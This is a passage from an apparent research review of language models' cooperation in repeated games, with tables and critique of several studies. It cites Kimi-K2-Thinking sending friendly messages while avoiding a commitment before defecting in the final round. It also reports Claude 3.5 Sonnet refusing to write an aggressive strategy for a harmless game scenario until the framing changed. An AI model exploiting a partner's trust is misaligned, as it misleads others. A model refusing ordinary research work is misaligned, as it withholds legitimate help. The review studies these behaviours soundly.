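An agent that plans to defect at the end may also avoid promising not to. *M3-BENCH* (2026) describes a game that both players knew would last ten rounds, in which Kimi-K2-Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, could send a short message before each move. Kimi's written reasoning gave more weight to its own interest as the game went on, and it defected in round ten. Its messages stayed friendly but made no clear commitment about the last round. This is a single game, chosen as an illustration, but it shows why a partner should ask for an explicit promise and not rely on a friendly tone.

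### When the end comes at random

A random end allows a more gradual test, because the experimenter can shorten the expected length of the game step by step. Pal and colleagues added one sentence to their single-round questions, giving a probability w that the interaction ends after each round. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 50 trials when w was 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, in that order.

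| Model | Opening move | After exploiting the partner (p_DC) | After mutual defection (p_DD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49, 45, 30, 10 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 24, 32, 10, 6 |
| GPT-4o | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 17, 17, 30, 13 |
| GPT-5 | 50, 50, 50, 49 | 43, 42, 39, 9 | 50, 49, 50, 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |

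No model ever cooperated right after a betrayal, and all of them nearly always continued mutual cooperation. (Another table in the paper gives different counts for two models. In that one, Gemini opened with cooperation 49, 37, 25 and 23 times, and GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection 41, 13, 27 and 28 times. Gemini's decline appears in both versions.)

Claude and Llama did not adjust to the size of w. This was reasonable for the opening move at the three lower values, where cooperating with a partner who reciprocates still earns more than defecting. Claude's later moves left it open to exploitation, because it responded like Forgiver at every value. Against Forgiver, a constant defector earns (6 − w)/(6 − 3w) times as much as a steady cooperator, an advantage of only 0.3 per cent when w is 0.01 but 22 per cent when w is 0.5.

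Llama's behaviour changed when the prompt stated a chance of the game stopping, but the size of that chance made no difference. When the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", Llama cooperated 49 times out of 50 after exploiting its partner. When the prompt gave even a 1 per cent chance of stopping, it never cooperated after exploiting its partner. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, reacted more strongly. Pal and colleagues point out that in the study by Akata and colleagues, it defected in every round once the prompt mentioned any chance of ending. But in the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, an OpenAI model cited a 75 per cent chance of the game ending and cooperated anyway.

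Gemini and GPT-5 changed in the direction that theory predicts. Gemini became less willing to open with cooperation, while GPT-5 kept opening with it but became less willing to resume cooperating after a defection. Most of GPT-5's change came between 0.2 and 0.5, which is roughly where a selfish player's best choice changes. But neither model's full strategy was a Nash equilibrium at any of the four values, whereas Llama's was at all four and GPT-4o's was at the lowest three. Llama's answers didn't change, and they happened to amount to grim trigger, which deters defection even in fairly short games. A model that adjusts to the length of the game can therefore still be easier to exploit than one that ignores it.

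People also cooperate less when they know which round is the last. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) adapted a human experiment that compared games of known length with games that ended at random but had the same expected length. People cooperated 21 per cent of the time when they knew the game had four rounds and 38 per cent when it lasted four rounds on average. For two rounds, the figures were 10 and 27 per cent. The six models in the study, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, also cooperated more when future rounds were possible, but Zheng and colleagues found that they applied this rule more rigidly than people did.

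### When cooperation costs more

Pal and colleagues then left the length of the game vague and increased x, the number of points a player lost by cooperating. Each act of cooperation gave the partner 10 points. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50 when x was 1, 5, 9 and 10.

| Model | Opening move | After mutual defection (p_DD) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 0 |
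| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46, 40, 5, 14 | 36, 1, 0, 0 |
| GPT-4o | 50, 50, 48, 50 | 47, 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50, 50, 48, 8 | 49, 37, 24, 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 48, 43, 19, 13 |

Claude played Forgiver at every x up to 9, where x is the number of points a player gives up by cooperating. Forgiver is a sound strategy only up to x = 5. A constant defector facing it alternates between 10 + x and x points, an average of 5 + x, while steady mutual cooperation earns 10. At x = 9, the defector averages 14 points a round and Claude averages 4.5, half of what Claude would get by always defecting. GPT-4o became stricter as x rose, and by x = 5 it had stopped cooperating after mutual defection, which protected it from constant defectors. GPT-5 also became stricter, but more slowly.

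When a player gives up 10 points to cooperate, the other player gains only those 10, so two cooperators earn exactly what two defectors earn and there is no dilemma. GPT-5 mostly stopped opening with cooperation in this case, but Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still did so in all 50 trials. It's hard to explain this as a calculation about future gains, because there were none. Their opening moves may reflect a norm of courtesy, or a response to the familiar form of the question that didn't take the payoffs into account.

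### How does Claude treat a cooperative partner at the end?

When Affonso told models that a game would last ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in the last round, while Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro never did. He puts the usual human figure at 10 to 20 per cent. He concludes that Claude may treat cooperation as an end in itself, whereas the Gemini models build trust to exploit it.

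These rates pool all of a model's partners, and a reciprocating model defects against a partner who has just defected whether or not the game is ending. So a figure of 57 per cent could reflect the partners and not the end. Let q be the share of Opus 4.6's partners that cooperated in round nine. Over all rounds, Opus cooperated after 92.8 per cent of its partners' cooperative moves and 4.5 per cent of their defections. If it kept to those rates, its cooperation in round ten would be

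0.928q + 0.045(1 − q),

which equals 0.569, the observed rate, when q is about 0.59. The table repeats this calculation for the other frontier models with published round-by-round rates. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from Affonso's data.

| Model | Cooperated in round nine | Cooperated in round ten | Partners' cooperation in round nine that would explain this | Partners' average cooperation, rounds one to nine |
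|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 59 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 60 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 63 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 29 | 71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1 | 0.0 | None | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 0.0 | None | 52 |

Ordinary reciprocity could fully explain how often the first three Claude models cooperated in the last round. This would require a below-average share of their partners to have cooperated in round nine. That is plausible for Opus 4.6, because its own cooperation had fallen from 79 per cent in round five to 56 per cent in round nine and many of its partners were programs that copy its moves. If 72 per cent of its partners had cooperated in round nine, Opus would normally have cooperated in 68 per cent of last rounds. Its actual rate was 11 points lower. That gap would then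 be an endgame effect, though no larger than the margin of error for 72 games.

Affonso measures the endgame effect by comparing round ten with round nine, which would miss any defection that began earlier. Some of Opus 4.6's decline after round seven could have been early endgame defection.

The counts set a lower limit on how often Opus 4.6 cooperates in the last round with a partner who has just cooperated. It cooperated in 41 of its 72 last rounds and forgave only eight defections in all its cooperation games, so at least 33 of the 41 must have been towards partners who had just cooperated. Even if all 31 of its last-round defections were also against such partners, it cooperated with 33 out of 64, or 52 per cent. The rate therefore lies between 52 and 100 per cent. That is enough to show that Opus 4.6 doesn't play like Gemini 3 Pro, but a partner deciding whether to trust it in a final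 exchange would want a narrower range. Affonso has published the raw moves, so anyone could calculate the exact rate by sorting the last rounds by the partner's move in round nine.

No plausible change in their partners' behaviour could explain the drop in cooperation among the models in the lower half of the table. The drop also appears in models from different companies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cooperated in one of 68 last rounds, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 roughly halved its cooperation. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a poor example of a model that cooperates until the last moment, because it cooperated in only 30 per cent of its games in round nine. Affonso classes a model as a strategic exploiter only if it is still cooperating more than half of the time at that point.

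Some last-round cooperation is compatible with pure self-interest, because not every game in the pool rewards defection at the end. In the shared-resource game, for example, a selfish player would hold back in the last round to avoid a collapse. Separate figures for the Prisoner's Dilemma would therefore be a better test.

### Preference, oversight or habit?

If the sorted data showed that Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperates with a cooperative partner in the last round, there would be several possible explanations. The model might prefer to return cooperation. It might fail to apply backward induction, or even to notice what the last round changes. Or it might reproduce a familiar way of playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Affonso favours preference as the explanation, and notes that Claude's written reasons mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But he grants that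 his design can't rule out that the models aren't inclined to apply backward induction.

If Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 have a settled preference, it is for repaying partners who have cooperated rather than for cooperating with anyone. Opus 4.6 hardly ever cooperated after a defection, and Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated in the single-round game. Such a preference could explain why Claude Sonnet 4 defected against a stranger but not against a partner it had played for nine rounds.

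Overlooking the final round is a reasonable explanation for why models didn't defect in Pal and colleagues' games, where most of them had to answer immediately. It is less convincing for Affonso's games, where the prompt numbered each round out of ten and the models could write out their reasons. GPT-4.1 almost always defected at the end of those games, so the prompt contained enough information for a model to recognize the final round. The models' written reasons can't show whether they overlooked it, because a model might mention fairness either way.

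A model can anticipate the end of a game without exploiting it. In another game, the centipede game, two players take turns either taking the larger share of a resource, which ends the game, or passing. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) compares a version in which both players get nothing if everyone passes with one in which they then split the resource equally. GPT-5.4 Nano and two small open-weight models took the larger share at most opportunities, roughly in line with backward induction. GPT-5.1 always passed in the equal-split version, but in the other version it became much more likely to take the larger share in the second half of the game. It evidently took the ending into account, so its passing in the equal-split version looks more like a preference for the fair outcome than an oversight.

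The evidence for habit comes mainly from models that respond to the type of game but not to its details. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes played a ten-round Public Goods game. They contributed more when the prompt described an open-ended game than a fixed-length one, but they did not contribute less in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Teo infers that the models retrieve a level of cooperation that suits the type of game rather than working it out from the current round. Qwen 2.5 is an old and fairly small family, so this is weak evidence about Opus 4.6. However, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved somewhat similarly, giving the same answers at every stopping probability and at every price up to 9.

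The explanations predict different responses to changes in the last round. If the model cooperates because it overlooks that the partner can no longer respond, telling it so should make it defect. If it prefers to repay cooperation, it should still cooperate after being told, but would probably do so less as the reward for defecting grew. If it cooperates out of habit, it should continue despite both changes, but stop when the experimenter disguises the game so well that the model no longer recognises it.

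## Do forgiving models survive among exploiters?

A model that keeps cooperating when the game is about to end loses points to partners that defect. The loss may be small in any one game, but it could matter if people drop agents that earn little and copy those that earn more. Evolutionary tournaments imitate this process by giving strategies that score above average more copies in the next phase and the others fewer. Every strategy's partners therefore change over time, and an exploiter that does well at first can run out of partners to exploit.

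### How the winners multiplied

Payne and Alloui-Cros used such a rule in the seven tournaments described earlier. They defined a strategy's fitness F as its average score per move in a phase. If the strategy has N copies and F̄ is the average fitness of all strategies still present, its provisional number of copies in the next phase is

N × (F / F̄)².

The average counts each strategy once, however many copies it has. Squaring the ratio enlarges the differences, so a strategy that scores 20 per cent above average grows by 44 per cent. The researchers then rounded to whole numbers and restored the original population size by removing copies of the lowest-scoring strategy or adding copies of the highest-scoring one.

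Rounding matters a lot in a population of 24. Before the final adjustment, a strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12 per cent above average. A strategy that scored 10 per cent above average in every phase would stay at two copies, but without rounding it would more than double over the four updates.

The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini did. Each began with two copies out of 24, or four out of 20 in the three-company tournament.

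| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation: Gemini, GPT-4o mini | Score per move: Gemini, GPT-4o mini | Final copies: Gemini, GPT-4o mini | Most numerous at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2%, 87.6% | 2.793, 2.803 | 2, 3 | Bayesian program (7) |
| 10%, random player restored each phase | 84.4%, 87.3% | 2.825, 2.745 | 3, 2 | Bayesian program and generous tit-for-tat (4 each) |
| 25% | 76.8%, 87.1% | 2.718, 2.657 | 2, 2 | All equal (2 each) |
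| 75% | 2.2%, 95.7% | 2.207, 2.171 | 16, 0 | Gemini (16) |
| 10%, three companies | 92.5%, 95.7% | Not published | 6, 3 | Gemini and Bayesian program (6 each) |

### Very short games

Each game had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, so a game lasts 1.33 rounds on average. Gemini almost always defected, and GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. By the fourth, the only survivors were Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat, a program that opens with defection and then copies its partner's previous move.

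The models' written explanations fit this difference. Gemini mentioned the length of the game in 146 of 148 sampled explanations, and GPT-4o mini did so in 3 of 10. Gemini mentioned the length and still cooperated in only one sampled case, where it had wrongly calculated that the game would last four rounds.

Gemini took two thirds of the places and GPT-4o mini took none, although their average scores were close, probably because the averages cover different phases. In the first phase, nine of the twelve strategies opened with cooperation, assuming that the Bayesian program did. A player who defected in the first round could therefore expect about 4.3 points in that round, and one who cooperated about 2.3. GPT-4o mini played only in the early phases, when it still met many cooperators. Gemini's average also includes the last two phases, in which it met only itself and suspicious tit-for-tat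 and scored 1 point in nearly every round, a third of what it could have scored if both players had cooperated.

GPT-4o mini, tit-for-tat and even grim trigger, which never forgives, all died out in this tournament. All three opened with cooperation, and the games usually ended before they could retaliate. Too much forgiveness doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini died out, since it cooperated only one time in six when it had a chance to respond to a betrayal.

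### Longer games

The results at 10 and 25 per cent say much less about which model is better. GPT-4o mini finished one copy ahead of Gemini at 10 per cent, but its score per move was only 0.01 points higher. When the researchers put a random player back in every phase, Gemini finished one copy ahead. (The text of the paper gives Gemini four copies at the end of that tournament, but its table gives three.)

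At 25 per cent, no strategy gained or lost a copy in any phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros see this as a balance between cooperation and exploitation. The rounding rule is a simpler explanation. The strategies did score differently, with Gemini ranked fourth out of twelve and GPT-4o mini eighth, but the differences were too small to add or remove a whole copy.

The three-company tournament is the best test of forgiveness in this set, because Claude 3 Haiku forgave more betrayals than GPT-4o mini and many more than Gemini. Claude finished with five copies, compared with six for Gemini and three for GPT-4o mini, so being the most forgiving model hurt it little.

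The rule may also partly explain GPT-4o mini's poor result there. It had five copies until the third phase, as many as Gemini, and then lost two at once. Its own score would have reduced it from five copies to three only if that score was at least 16 per cent below average. More probably, the other strategies' gains made the population too large, and the adjustment removed copies of GPT-4o mini because it had the lowest score of the four main players, perhaps by a small margin.

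Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a second run could easily reverse a lead of one or two copies. The result at 75 per cent is more reliable, since Gemini switched almost entirely to defection and the payoffs in such short games heavily favour defectors. But these models are now old, and nobody has published the same test for their successors.

### Strategies written in advance

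In a study by Willis and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote their strategies beforehand, so the simulations take little computation to repeat. Each simulated player has one of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative or neutral), and for each match of 1,000 rounds it draws one of the 25 strategies written for that attitude. After every player has played every other, one player is copied, with a probability proportional to its total score, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This process, called a Moran process, repeats until all the players have the same attitude.

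Chance strongly affects the outcome of a Moran process, so the results need a baseline in which all attitudes earn the same. In that case, an attitude that began with a third of the players would take over in a third of the runs.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, running each condition 500 times with populations of 12 players. In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) added four models from Chinese laboratories. The populations began with either four players of each attitude or eight aggressive players and two of each of the others. Some runs included mistaken moves at the original study's rate of 10 per cent.

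Each model wrote strategies under three prompts. The basic prompt described the game. The scenario prompt disguised it as something like a trade negotiation. The self-critique prompt had the model criticize its first strategy and rewrite it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which aggressive players took over under each prompt, in the order above.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, mistakes | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, mistakes |
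|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 14, 13, 19 | 16, 23, 28 | 66, 35, 49 | 59, 60, 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4, 14, 16 | 15, 17, 37 | 36, 41, 50 | 41, 61, 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2, 5, 23 | 24, 28, 29 | 12, 32, 59 | 60, 64, 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2, 24, 21 | 20, 40, 36 | 24, 65, 56 | 61, 77, 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14, 19, 27 | 31, 36, 32 | 36, 60, 62 | 63, 70, 66 |
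| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2, 12, 4 | 14, 31, 25 | 22, 46, 28 | 52, 66, 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9, 13, 16 | 42, 40, 38 | 37, 48, 44 | 75, 72, 74 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1, 14, 12 | 44, 31, 29 | 19, 36, 43 | 77, 67, 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2, 18, 13 | 28, 31, 25 | 17, 57, 38 | 59, 63, 55 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8, 21, 23 | 35, 41, 35 | 45, 70, 55 | 72, 80, 66 |

In games without mistakes, aggressive players took over much less often than chance would predict. From an equal start, they won an average of about 13 per cent of runs, both with the four newer Western models and with the four Chinese ones. When they began as the majority, they won about 42 per cent. They won more often than chance would predict only with GLM-5.1 under the scenario prompt.

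Zúñiga Bolívar mainly measures how often the cooperative attitude won more runs than either of the others. It did so in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt in the May study and 6 of 12 in the August study. This count is less useful than the aggressive share because cooperative and neutral strategies mostly play alike, opening with cooperation and then roughly following tit-for-tat, so which of them takes over is often close to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the basic prompt, each won 49 per cent of runs. This similarity also means that an "equal start" usually pits eight reciprocators against four aggressors, which already favours the reciprocators.

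### Why the aggressors usually lost

The payoffs between attitudes explain most of the table. Under the basic prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned little more than 1 point a round against any opponent. Its cooperative strategies earned about 1.07 against aggressive ones, but 3.00 against one another and 2.90 against neutral ones. In a population with eight aggressive players, three of a cooperative player's eleven partners are still cooperative or neutral. With these payoffs, it would average 1.58 points a round, compared with 1.04 for an aggressive player.

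Gemini 2.5 Flash's strategies under the scenario prompt were easier to exploit. Its cooperative strategies earned 2.57 against one another but only 0.99 against aggressive ones, which earned 1.80 in those matches. If the types started in equal numbers, a cooperative player would average 1.82 and an aggressive one 1.57. With eight aggressive players at the start, the cooperative player would average 1.33 and the aggressive one 1.43. Whether the cooperative strategies outscore exploiters can therefore depend on how many exploiters there are at the start.

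Match length also explains why reciprocators did well here but died out in the tournament where each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round. A player who cooperates first and then retaliates loses a few points to an aggressor at the start. Over 1,000 rounds that loss is trivial, but in a game of one or two rounds it is most of the score.

The aggressive strategies may also have been badly written. Willis and colleagues entered strategies with each of the three attitudes in a separate tournament against 11 standard programs, including tit-for-tat and a random player, and repeated it 200 times. For both models, the cooperative and neutral strategies did well and the aggressive ones did badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academics sharing their findings until the researchers replaced the academics with commercial engineers.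 A model trained to exploit others might write much stronger aggressive strategies.

### Mistakes remove the advantage

When moves could go wrong, aggressive players took over from an equal start in about 29 per cent of runs for the newer Western models and 35 per cent for the Chinese ones. When they started as a majority, they took over in 65 and 68 per cent of runs, respectively. These averages are all close to what chance would produce, so mistakes mostly removed the cooperators' advantage without giving the aggressive players a large one.

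In Willis and colleagues' matches, mistakes hurt cooperative strategies by setting off spirals of retaliation between them. Under the original payoffs, two cooperative strategies by GPT-4o earned 3.00 points a round without mistakes and 2.62 with them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure fell from 2.99 to 2.07. Two copies of tit-for-tat would do better than that, averaging 2.25 in long matches with this many mistakes because they would spend equal time in all four outcomes. Aggressive strategies earned about as much from cooperative ones with mistakes as without.

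Zúñiga Bolívar reports that mistakes lowered the cooperative share by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but does not claim an improvement because the difference could be due to chance. The aggressive share rose more for the newer model. Averaged over the three prompts, mistakes raised it from 10 to 27 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 11 to 23 per cent for 3.5 Sonnet. These results give no good evidence that newer Claude models write strategies that cope better with mistakes.

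### When is an aggressive strategy aggressive?

Self-critique usually helped the aggressive strategies, and in all eight newer models it raised their earnings relative to cooperative strategies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive strategies earned 61 per cent as much as cooperative ones under the basic prompt and 91 per cent as much after self-critique. When they started as the majority, their share of takeovers rose from 12 to 59 per cent. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that asking models to improve their own strategies could make populations of deployed agents more aggressive.

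But the rewritten strategies were much less aggressive than the originals. When two of Claude's aggressive strategies played each other, each earned 1.00 point a round before self-critique, which is the payoff for constant mutual defection, and 2.43 afterward. The gap in cooperation rates between its cooperative and aggressive strategies shrank from 56 percentage points to 16. A takeover by the rewritten strategies would therefore leave a population that cooperates most of the time. The takeover shares classify each strategy by the attitude its prompt requested rather than by how it plays, so equal aggressive shares under different prompts don't imply equal harm.

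### How much do the laboratories differ?

According to Zúñiga Bolívar, a model's developer predicted the results of the May study better than its generation did. The figures for Google weaken this claim. Under the basic prompt and from an equal start, aggressive players took over in 14 per cent of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 2 per cent with each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The only significant differences were between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other three, including the other Google model.

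Each model in the May study also turned its own plans into code, so some of the differences could reflect programming skill. In the August study, Zúñiga Bolívar had GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for all four Chinese models. The aggressive share still ranged from 1 per cent for Qwen3-Max to 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and four of the six pairwise differences were significant. The share averaged 5 per cent for both the Chinese models and the four Western ones, so knowing that a model is Chinese does not help predict its share.

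As a check, Zúñiga Bolívar had a DeepSeek model recode a tenth of the strategies. No aggressive share changed by more than 4 points, but the number of combinations that favoured the cooperative attitude rose from 6 to 9 of 12. This is a weak test because nine tenths of the code stayed the same.

The significance tests also don't account for the possibility that the same model would write different strategies if asked again. The five hundred runs measure precisely how one set of 75 strategies performs. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges this limit in the May study.

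The August study groups Qwen with Kimi as resistant to aggressive takeover, and DeepSeek with GLM as prone to it, but this grouping doesn't hold when matches include mistakes. Under the basic prompt, Qwen had the lowest aggressive share of all ten models from an equal start, at 1 per cent, but with mistakes it had the highest, at 44 per cent. This happened even though the study used separate strategies written for matches with mistakes. Kimi resisted takeover better, so it alone among the four looks like a reasonable choice where mistakes are common.

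### Hundreds of agents

Punishing an exploiter is harder in a large group because withholding cooperation hurts everyone. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 4 to 256 players in which each player saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three 20-round games.

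In the Public Goods game, players contributed everything or nothing, and the pool doubled. In the collective-risk game, everyone earned a bonus if at least half the group contributed. In the shared-resource game, players harvested a stock that regrew unless they took too much.

To test resistance to selfish strategies, the researchers varied the mix of selfish and collective strategies and measured each group's total earnings. No model was the most resistant in every game. In the Public Goods game, groups using Gemini's strategies earned well even when all of them were selfish. With Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini, earnings collapsed when the collective share was around 40 per cent, and mostly selfish GPT-5.4 Mini groups earned almost the minimum possible. Claude did best in the collective-risk game, where it needed about 40 per cent collective strategies for good results, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4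 Mini and 50 for Gemini. In the shared-resource game, Gemini did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 even its collective strategies earned only half of the possible total.

Gemini's resistance in the Public Goods game came from its selfish strategies, which were less selfish than the other models'. They cooperated in the first round far more often, which the researchers think was the key difference. But Gemini's collective strategies were the least cooperative of the three models' in every game.

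The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy one another's choice of model and attitude. Each user compared earnings with another user picked at random. If the other had earned d more, on a scale from 0 to 1, the user copied that choice with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Selection was gentle, since a user who had earned 0.1 less than the other copied 52.5 per cent of the time, and one who had earned 0.1 more still copied 47.5 per cent of the time. Small random changes kept every option available. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs. Earnings are scaled from 0 per cent for the worst possible total to 100 per cent for the best.

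| Game | Groups of 4: collective share | Groups of 4: earnings | Groups of 64: collective share | Groups of 64: earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the large groups, and earnings collapsed in all three games. A few small groups will by chance contain only collective players, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. This almost never happens in a group of 64. Contributors to the Public Goods game also lose more in the larger groups, where they get back only 0.03 of each point they contribute, compared with 0.5 in a group of four.

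GPT-5.4 Mini's results depended heavily on the setting. Its aggressive strategies did badly in the two-player matches under the basic prompt, but in groups of 64 its selfish strategies were the most successful of all, reaching 65 per cent of the population in the Public Goods game and 80 per cent in the collective-risk game. The two prompts asked for somewhat different attitudes, but both sets of strategies were quick to defect. This hurts a strategy when a partner can retaliate directly and helps it when the only way to retaliate is to stop contributing to everyone.

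These results describe where imitation leads under the study's assumptions, but real users might stay with a familiar product or care about more than earnings. The results changed little when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four. When users responded more strongly to differences in earnings, the collective share generally fell further, though earnings in the small shared-resource groups rose because more users switched to Gemini.

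## How do models behave in Public Goods games?

Withdrawing a contribution punishes the other contributors as well as the free-rider. In a game with seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, a player who contributes nothing gains 15.4 tokens compared with contributing everything. If one contributor responds by withdrawing too, the free-rider and the five remaining contributors each lose 4.6 tokens, while the player who withdrew gains 15.4 in the short run. Because this retaliation looks the same as free-riding, the others can't tell whether to retaliate in turn.

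Paying to fine an individual, which economists call costly punishment, is more precise. If each token spent on a fine takes 3 tokens from its target, the six contributors can wipe out the free-rider's gain by spending 1 token each. But each contributor would rather let the others pay, so punishment is also a kind of public good.

### A choice between groups with and without sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their game, in which agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without, on a 2006 experiment with people by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. All seven agents were copies of one model. Members of the group with sanctions saw one another's contributions before they decided whether to spend any of their 20 extra tokens on fines or rewards. (Agents in the other group seem to have kept the same 20 tokens, because the published payoffs would otherwise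 be too high.)

The agents saw their own last five rounds and an anonymous record of everyone's choices, but they could not talk. The researchers reshuffled the agents' ID numbers every round, so an agent could punish a low contribution but could not track the low contributor across rounds. The prompt gave the agents no goal.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Fines per reward | Payoff per round | Path over the rounds |
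|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 | High and sustained |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 | High and sustained |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 | High and sustained |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 | High and sustained |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 | Fixed |
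| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 | Fixed |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 | Fell to zero |
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | Near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 | | |

The last five models in the table are OpenAI reasoning models, and all of them contributed less than the four ordinary models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to become free-riders. This describes o1-mini and o1-preview well, but it fits o3-mini less well, since at low and medium effort that model gave about half of its tokens almost regardless of what happened. Its average contribution also rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although one would expect it to fall if reasoning itself caused free-riding. The figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini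 each come from a single run, while the other models had five runs each.

o3-mini at high effort contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini but earned less. Without fines, contributions at that level would have earned each agent about 47.5 tokens a round. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a fine destroys 4 of the group's tokens. The actual payoff was 37, so fines must have destroyed more than 10 tokens per agent a round. GPT-4o hardly ever fined anyone and earned the most, although it contributed less than the other ordinary models.

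The agents explained each decision, and GPT-4o classified the explanations. When deciding how much to contribute, the four cooperative models gave cooperative reasons 92 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for o1-mini. But the cooperative models also mentioned maximizing their own payoff more often, in 85 per cent of cases compared with 51 per cent for o1-mini. In one explanation, Llama wrote that a larger pool would raise its own payoff, although a token put into a pool shared by seven agents returns only 0.23 to the agent that gives it. Some of the cooperation may therefore come from a mistake about the payoffs. Llama also wrote that a large contribution might earn it rewards, which was a more reasonable argument in groups that gave about 17 rewards for every fine.

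Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then varied the game for Llama and o1-mini. Llama contributed between 86 and 95 per cent of its tokens in every version, even with a multiplier of 1.2, when full cooperation earns each agent only 4 extra tokens. o1-mini contributed between 7 and 50 per cent. It contributed least with a multiplier of 2.5, even though a higher multiplier reduces the loss from each token contributed. When the game was described as a community project, the share of o1-mini's contributions at or below 5 tokens fell from 69 to 46 per cent. Some of this is noise because each version was run only once, but neither model seems to have adjusted sensibly to the value of contributing.

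The ordinary models never faced a free-rider, so their reluctance to fine doesn't show that they would tolerate one. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this more directly by describing an offence. In one game, the model has given its partner 50 points and received nothing, and it can give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. Out of 100 trials, GPT-4o punished the partner in 13 and the reasoning model o1 in 4. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in all 100 and its reasoning version in 74, while DeepSeek V3 did so in 90 and the reasoning model R1 in 79. Reasoning models punished less within each family, including Anthropic's, but the differences between families were larger, and Google's reasoning model punished far more often than GPT-4o.

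When a player had taken points from a third person, GPT-4o punished the taker in 98 trials and o1 in 59. GPT-4o may respond more strongly to taking than to failing to give, or more strongly to other people's losses than to its own.

### Does reasoning cause free-riding?

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary and reasoning models from four developers in a single-round, four-player Public Goods game. Each player starts with 100 points and contributes all or none of them to a pool, which then doubles. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in this game and in a similar single-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

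| Ordinary model, then reasoning model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods |
|---|---|---|
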